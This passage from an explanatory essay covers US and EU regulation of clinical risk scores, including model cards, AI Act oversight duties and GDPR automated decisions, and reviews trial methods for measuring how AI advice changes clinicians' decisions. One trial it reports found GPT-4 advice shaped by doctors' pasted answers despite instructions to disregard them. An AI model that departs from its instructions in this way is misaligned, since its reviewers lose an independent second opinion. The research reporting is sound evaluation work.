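The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions", which Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. That definition includes even an ordinary logistic regression. It also doesn't depend on whether a clinician can check the output, so the rule applied to tools whether or not the FDA regards them as devices.

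From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers had to write the information in plain language and provide it on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They also had to state whether the tool used particular demographic data.

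In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model cards as part of a wider deregulation. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter to the agency about the plan, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

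ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It was much less sweeping than the proposal, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The agency removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. But it still eliminated the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Vendors may still publish them voluntarily. The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

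ONC's point about clinical utility was reasonable, since a busy nurse is unlikely to open a 31-item description before answering a page. The cards were probably more useful to the people who choose and configure software. A hospital analyst who read that the hypothetical model used doctors' orders as inputs could have suspected that its accuracy was inflated. A card with results by age might have prompted a check on patients under 40. The hospital would still have needed its own records to find the error in that group, and no card could have shown that the nurses had stopped responding.

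Vendors will no longer have to publish a model card to keep their software certified. This matters most for an alert that the FDA considers a device but has never reviewed, because its vendor has not had to defend its evidence to the agency either. A hospital with enough bargaining power can still demand the same information in its contract.

### What Article 14 asks of providers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes the opposite approach to the American exemption. The possibility of human review does not take a medical system out of regulation. Instead, it is one of the things the law requires. Article 14 says that providers, the companies that develop or sell high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

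- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform the provider of risks. The authority requirement could matter where managers put pressure on staff, because a coordinator who faces discipline for departing from a forecast arguably lacks the authority to override it.

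The Act's weak point is its requirement on automation bias. A provider must enable staff to remain aware of the bias, and could try to do so with a warning in the manual and a training session. Yet the physicians in Pakistan still followed a chatbot's wrong advice after a course on AI. The word "effectively" in Article 14 arguably requires evidence that oversight works in practice, but the article does not specify a test or a minimum rate of caught errors.

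These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Those products include medical devices, according to National Law Review. The original date for them was 2 August 2027.

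A deterioration alert would normally count as a medical device. EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and AI that needs such an assessment is high-risk under the AI Act. Software that only adds up the points of a score like NEWS is probably outside the Act, because humans wrote all its rules. This distinction has little to do with accuracy, since NEWS outperformed the Epic index in the Yale comparison.

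Once the duties apply, the assessment could reveal the hypothetical alert's inflated accuracy, because the Act also sets requirements for accuracy and training data. The hospital's logs could show that nurses close most pages within seconds, but someone would have to analyse them, and Article 26 does not explicitly require hospitals to measure how staff respond. Even a nurse who followed Article 14 perfectly would not see the error for patients under 40. It would be found only if the provider or the hospital compared predictions with outcomes by age at this site.

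### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. An advisory score seems to fall outside this rule because a human makes the decision.

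The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reasoning for credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

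The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the agency that produced the score could say it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

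Under this test, whether the law applies depends on how people actually use a score, whereas the American exemption depends on what the software is for. The judgment concerned credit, so whether it applies to medicine is open to interpretation. It would be easiest to extend to an insurer that ends payment when a forecast expires, because that also involves a contract and a clear loss. The case would also be strong for a transplant service that refused patients on the basis of a survival score.

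The case for treating most clinical scores as decisions is weaker. Doctors in the Maastricht trial almost never changed a plan after seeing the score, so they did not draw strongly on it. In Tennessee, clinicians let about 90% of default referrals go ahead, but the immediate effect of a referral was a phone call that the patient could decline. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that clinicians relied on the score.

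With the hypothetical alert, a nurse is supposed to examine the patient before anything changes, so for flagged patients the score probably isn't the decision. Patients below the 10% threshold are a harder case, because the software alone determines that no nurse is paged about them, and no human reviews that result. The hospital could answer that these patients still receive ordinary ward care, and that going without an extra check is not a significant enough effect.

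If Article 22 did apply, a hospital generally could not use health data in automated decisions unless the patient had explicitly consented or a law permitted it for reasons of substantial public interest. The usual legal basis for handling health data, that the hospital needs it to provide care, would not be enough. A hospital would therefore have a strong incentive to show that its staff really exercise judgement.

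Patients would also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A patient might learn from such an explanation that the alert had used someone else's blood test, but one patient's explanation would not reveal that the model underestimates risk for everyone under 40. It would also come too late to help someone who will deteriorate within 12 hours.

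### Green's objection and the reply

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the assumption that people can judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, but that research shows people cannot do this reliably.

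Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency that could not defend a flawed algorithm on its merits can point to the human who has the final say. The oversight policy then makes the tool seem acceptable without improving it, and draws attention away from the people who chose to buy it. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review this justification before the agency adopted the tool.

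Green's evidence is about governments, and clinicians differ from many officials in their training and in their ability to examine the person they are making a decision about. His argument still fits the American exemption well, because a developer can avoid FDA review by designing software so that clinicians can check its recommendations, and no one has to show that these checks work. The argument applies less to Article 14, which requires human oversight in addition to rules on accuracy and data, not in place of them.

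One reply is that imperfect review still prevents some harm. For example, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses. Clinicians also reject good advice, so review can cause harm, but that is a reason to test review rather than abolish it.

The laws described here can more reasonably rely on clinicians to catch a mistake about one patient than to notice that a model is badly calibrated. A nurse who gets a page about a patient with a high breathing rate may find that the patient has just climbed the stairs. The same nurse could work for years without discovering that the model underestimates risk in younger patients, because that error shows up only in the records of many patients. More training or a better explanation on the screen would do little to help the nurse discover it.

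The other reply is that a human decision-maker keeps responsibility identifiable. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, complain to a licensing board or sue, but can't do any of this with a score. This is a real advantage if the person held responsible had some control over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. If a patient dies after a nurse closes a page, the log will show which nurse closed it, but not who at the hospital chose a threshold that produced dozens of false alarms for every real one, or who at the vendor approved the accuracy figures.

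## Measuring and limiting a score's influence

A hospital may know how often its nurses close an alert but not how many decisions the alert changes. For that, it also needs to know what the same staff would have done without the alert. Few products have had such a test. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and studies had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

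### Running the score in silence

Before launch, a hospital can run a score on current patients without showing it to anyone who treats them. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such silent trials in pathology, cites a review that identified 75 of them in 16 countries.

A silent trial shows whether the model works with the hospital's own patients and data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format differed from the development data. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

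Silent running also provides a baseline for measuring influence. If doctors already examine 80% of the patients the score would flag, and do so within an hour, an alert can raise that figure by at most 20 percentage points. But the baseline comes from an earlier period, so a later change in care may have other causes. Silent running also can't show how clinicians will respond to the score. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for managing medical AI, therefore treats success in silent running as insufficient reason to launch.

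The main drawbacks are a delay of weeks or months and the work of connecting the model to live records. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American ethics boards can usually expedite their review of such studies but require checks for bias across patient groups. The ethical difficulty is that a hidden score may correctly flag a patient nobody is worried about. While the score is unproven, the hospital isn't withholding anything it knows to be useful. This argument weakens as good results accumulate, so the hospital should decide in advance when the silent period will end.

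### Recording the decision before and after the advice

A more direct method is to record a clinician's decision, show the advice and record the decision again. The MARS-ED researchers used this method and found that doctors changed one plan in 644. If the decision is a number, the weight of advice measures how far it moved. If it is a treatment plan, someone has to judge whether the revised plan is better.

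*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to do this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and assessed the plans without knowing which came before the feedback. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

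A study from Kenya shows why counting changes is not enough. Between July and September 2024, staff at 16 primary care clinics could press a button for advice from GPT-4o. Most were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. Physicians reviewed the notes and advice from 1,469 visits for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The advice led to no changes in 62% of visits, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

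The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits. Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, or 58% in total. The reviewers also found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, but judged that the advice had reduced a risk in only 118 of these cases, about a fifth. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

Recording a clinician's decision before and after they see the score shows how far they moved on that case. It can't show how much of the change came from the score, because people also correct themselves when asked to check their work. A control group that reconsiders its decisions without seeing a score would solve this problem. Writing down a first decision may also make clinicians reluctant to abandon it, so the method could underestimate the influence of a score that they normally see before deciding.

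The main drawback is the time it takes clinicians, which usually limits the method to a sample of cases. There is little ethical objection because everyone gets the advice, but clinicians should not have to fill in a form before responding to an emergency.

### Withholding the score at random

A hospital can isolate the effect of seeing a score by calculating it for every patient but showing it to clinicians only for a random selection. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of this kind from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature. In about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge received a risk score and a recommendation.

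The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings with the score and 69.9% of those without it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Yet the share of people who had to post cash bail was almost the same, at 25.6% with the score and 25.2% without it. The score seems to have moved some decisions towards bail and others away from it. A hospital that tracked only its total number of transfers to intensive care could miss a score's influence in the same way.

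Measuring whether decisions improved is harder. If a doctor moves a patient to intensive care, nobody learns whether that patient would have deteriorated on the ward. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The hospital can see the error of leaving a patient on the ward who then deteriorates, but not the error of moving a patient who would have been fine there.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random withholding still reveals the change in total errors. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same number of patients who would do well on the ward. If more such patients stay there in one group, that group must have fewer needless transfers. Therefore

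change in errors = change in patients who stay and deteriorate − change in patients who stay and do well

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients. Without the score, 900 stay on the ward, of whom 60 deteriorate and 840 do well. With it, 890 stay, of whom 45 deteriorate and 845 do well. The number of errors changes by (45 − 60) − (845 − 840) = −20, with 15 fewer missed deteriorations and 5 fewer needless transfers. In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors.

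The calculation assumes that the score affects the patient only through the decision under study. This is often false on a ward, because a nurse who sees a high score may check the patient more often even if nobody orders a transfer. The hospital can still compare outcomes between the two groups, but it can't attribute the difference to better transfer decisions.

When a trial randomises patients, a clinician can apply what they learned from one patient's score to patients in the comparison group. Randomising clinicians instead avoids this, but it requires a larger trial because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The standard formula multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With 94 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs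 1.93 times as many patients.

Withholding the score is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it helps. Even then, an ethics board may object, as one did when it barred two hospitals from the second kidney-alert trial. The hospital also has to decide what it would tell a family whose relative died after the software calculated a warning but did not display it.

### Comparing patients around a threshold that moves

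If a hospital can't withhold a score, it can compare patients just above and just below the threshold. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* applies this method to the "abnormal" flag beside high results on a prostate test. The risk of cancer is nearly the same on either side of the threshold, so a jump in further tests there is an effect of the flag.

This method uses records that the hospital already has, and no patient loses a warning for the sake of research. But the records have to show which alerts reached staff. At Stanford, the database included test alerts that never reached the care team for some patients below the threshold, and Gallo and colleagues could not reliably separate out these patients.

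The standard method also assumes that the model and threshold stay fixed, but hospitals often update both. If a clinic recalibrates its model after seeing what happened to January's patients, the scores of February's patients depend partly on January's treatments. This dependence, which statisticians call interference, invalidates the usual calculation.

In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare patients seen before and after an update. For each patient, they calculate the score under every version of the model and threshold that the hospital has used, and they call these scores counterfactual risks. Suppose two patients would each score 12% under every version of the model. One arrives when the threshold is 10% and gets a referral, while the other arrives after it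 has risen to 15% and does not. The two are comparable even though they arrived at different times, so an update can create useful comparisons.

The quantity they estimate is

β(r) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = r]

This is the average difference between a patient's outcome with the intervention, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), among patients whose score R equals r. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from a patient's whole set of scores, with separate curves for patients who crossed the threshold and patients who did not.
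2. Use the model to predict each patient's outcome both with and without the intervention.
3. Average the differences, giving the most weight to patients whose score under the current version is closest to r.

The method makes the usual assumption that nobody manipulates the score. Its two other main assumptions are that outcomes vary smoothly with the whole set of scores and that the hospital can reconstruct those scores, which requires keeping every old version of the model and the data that went into it.

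So far the method has worked on simulated patients. In one simulation, a heart disease prevention programme had room for 30% of patients, so the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. In another simulation, which recalibrated the model itself, the estimate was less precise, at 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) compared with a true effect of 9.0.

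Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to make later ones small and infrequent, because frequent updates may respond to random noise. Their method measures the effect of crossing the threshold, whether or not the clinician then follows the advice, which is often what a hospital with an advisory score wants to know. Like any regression discontinuity design, it needs more patients than a randomised trial.

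### What to keep on record after launch

Because a model's AUC can fall when an alert works and rise when it does harm, a monitoring record should include treatment and outcomes as well. For a deterioration alert, it might look like this:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every score, with the model version and threshold | Whether a rise in alerts comes from sicker patients or an update |
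| Who received each alert, and what they did in the next hour | Responses that override clicks miss |
| The same actions for patients whose alerts the hospital withheld at random | What staff would have done anyway |
| Transfers, deaths and complications of treatment, with and without the alert | Whether the changed decisions helped |
| Patients who deteriorated without an alert | Possible errors of omission |
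| Predicted and observed risk by age, sex, race and ward | Groups in which the same score means a different risk |
| Treatment of patients with the same score, by the same groups | Whether staff act on the score more for some patients than for others |
| AUC and calibration among patients without the alert | How well the model predicts when it can't influence care |

The *Clinical Harness* proposal adds repeated overrides, safety events and changes in guidelines. It also recommends setting triggers in advance for recalibrating, suspending or retiring a model. Otherwise, staff would have to judge how bad a result is after seeing it, when they may have reasons to play it down.

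Effects on decisions are much easier to detect than effects on deaths. Suppose a hospital has two alerts a day, or 730 a year, and withholds 10% of them at random. If nurses examine 60% of patients within an hour when they get the alert and 30% when they don't, the estimated difference is 30 percentage points, give or take 11. If 10% of patients die when the alert is shown and 12% when it is withheld, the difference is 2 points, give or take 8. After a year, the hospital would know that the alert changes care but not whether it saves lives. To find out, it would have to pool data with other hospitals or continue the experiment for many years.

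### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Once a hospital can measure a score's influence, it can test ways to change it, such as varying whether clinicians see the advice before or after giving their own opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a custom version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed a written case. The model then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first and could then revise it.

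Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's advice before assessing the case and 82% when they saw it afterward, a difference that could be due to chance (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The second group had scored 75% before seeing the advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). In the second group, scores on these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the advice. The trial did not include deliberate errors in the advice, so it does not show which order better protects doctors from wrong advice.

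When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case, and this seems to have influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses also appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. A second opinion of this kind partly repeats the first, much as Epic's original sepsis model partly reflected doctors' orders. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer and hiding the result until the doctor has finished.

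Advice that comes late may also have little effect, as MARS-ED suggested. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which computer suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Asking for the clinician's judgement before showing the score keeps that judgement independent, but the clinician may then be less willing to change it.

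### A recommendation or a description

Hospitals can also choose whether software tells staff what to do or only describes the risk. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight invented crisis-line calls, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as to call the police, while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The researchers had trained one version of the model to recommend the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

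Without AI, clinicians showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for Black men than for white men (6% to 125%), and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the call did not mention (1% to 121%). With biased flags, neither difference was significant. But for Black men, the intervals for recommendations and flags overlap considerably, so the advantage of flags is uncertain.

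The evidence that flags had less influence than recommendations is clearer. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so (odds ratio 2.82, 95% confidence interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33). But the flags' gentler wording also reduced the unbiased model's influence, with odds ratios of 1.57 for its flags and 2.74 for its recommendations.

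A newer experiment had a different result. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs in up to six difficult cases. The model gave one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

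Physicians who always followed the model's recommendation in these cases would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% of the time for those shown options to consider, 42.9% for those shown options to avoid and 47.1% for those given no advice. Physicians did significantly better with the recommendation than with options to avoid, but not significantly better than with no advice.

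Physicians sometimes followed bad recommendations, but they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from the bad one, such as slightly more fluid, and these choices were often optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient. The evidence for this is thin, since only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder. The model could also mislead physicians by marking a good treatment as one to avoid. In those cases, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

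The two experiments' results may differ because their participants had different choices. A person choosing between police and medical help can only accept or reject a recommendation, while a physician can adjust a dose. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 experiment on medical emergencies, also supports giving recommendations. Providers made better decisions with information and a recommendation together, but information alone was not significantly better than no AI. *Owning Decisions* points out that a system that only describes a risk can still favour certain goals and values.

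### A required reason or a default order

Hospitals can make advice more influential by requiring clinicians to give a reason for not following it, or by using a default order. A trial led by the University of Pennsylvania is comparing these approaches in 48 hospitals at two health systems, with a target of more than 78,000 patients. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, patients qualify if their model-predicted risk of dying within a year is 70% or more.

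For patients with a risk of 70% to 94%, hospitals in one group provide usual care. In another group, trained general clinicians get an alert with a question about which aspects of palliative care they have addressed, and must briefly explain if they have addressed none. In the third, the software orders a specialist consultation by default, and clinicians have 24 hours to cancel it. Patients with a risk of 95% or more get the default order in every group.

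The trial started in February 2026 and has no results yet. The main outcome is days alive and out of hospital over about six months, and the researchers expect to finish collecting data on it in November 2029. They will also ask some patients about quality of life and whether their care matched their goals. The trial will not isolate the effect of requiring a reason, because the group with that requirement also differs in who provides the care and what training they have. It also will not show whether the model selects patients better than a simpler rule, since every group uses the model.

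### How much influence to allow

Advice that changes no decisions can do no harm, but it can do no good either. Let G be the number of cases where the advice is right and the clinician would have been wrong, and B the number where the advice is wrong and the clinician would have been right. If clinicians follow the advice in a share g of the G cases and a share b of the B cases, then

gain in correct decisions = g × G − b × B

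Suppose G is 100 and B is 40. If clinicians follow the advice half the time in both kinds of case, they gain 50 correct decisions and lose 20, a net gain of 30. If the hospital makes the advice so unobtrusive that they follow it only a tenth of the time, they gain 10 and lose 4, a net gain of 6. The unobtrusive design prevents 16 errors but also gives up 40 correct decisions.

Less influence is better if B is larger than G, which might be true for one group of patients even when the model is accurate overall. If B is not larger than G, a hospital should look for designs that reduce b more than g. The formula counts all errors equally, so a hospital would also have to account for how serious each error is.

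### Language models as advisers

Many of these lessons also apply to language models. The timing of advice matters, as Everett and colleagues found, and so does whether it appears by default. When clinicians at a group of clinics in Kenya had to press a button to get advice, they did so in 47% of visits. For a later trial at the same clinics, developers changed the system so that recommendations appeared automatically while the clinician was writing notes. In that trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

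Reviewers judged that officers with the system wrote better treatment plans (adjusted odds ratio for an appropriate plan 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the system and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore shows that the advice changed recorded care but does not show that patients did better. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by Sam Waton and Jishnu Das indicating that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events, such as death or admission to hospital.

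Other methods are harder to apply to a language model. It usually has no fixed threshold, so researchers have no cut-off around which to compare patients. Its advice is also free text, so they can't calculate a weight of advice, and the same recommendation can be more or less persuasive depending on its wording. They can instead list the possible decisions beforehand and record how far the clinician moves towards the recommended one, as Sivaraman and colleagues did with their grid of treatments.

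Language models and their instructions also change often. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions, organisations edit their prompts, and the documents a system consults change over time. The results of a trial of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next, which could be more accurate but also more persuasive when it is wrong. A hospital can record each version and run a new one silently alongside the old. But if the supplier has withdrawn an old version, the hospital may not be able to reconstruct what it would have advised, which the 2025 method for moving thresholds requires. Everett and colleagues also found that different doctors could get different answers for the same case.

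A chatbot can't run entirely in silent mode, because its advice depends on what people ask. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), a study at Singapore General Hospital, nurses and doctors could question the chatbot only after making their decisions. This protected patients from its errors, but staff who have already decided may ask different questions from those who are still unsure.

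Small audits can be falsely reassuring too. Before the Kenyan studies, the clinics' operator reviewed 100 of its system's answers and found no harmful ones, according to OpenAI, which supplied the model. Reviewers later judged 7.8% of answers potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 is less than 1 in 1,000, so the two reviews probably used different standards. Clinicians' approval is also a poor guide. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, doctors' satisfaction with answers did not correlate with the accuracy of the literature cited in them.

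Clinicians also choose when to consult a language model. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports that German trainees in general practice said they typically thought about a case first and then used a model to check their ideas, especially when uncertain. Visits in which a doctor consults a model are therefore likely to be harder than other visits, and comparing the two would make the model look worse than it is. A hospital can avoid this by randomising who has access to the model and comparing everyone with access, including those who never use it, to everyone without.
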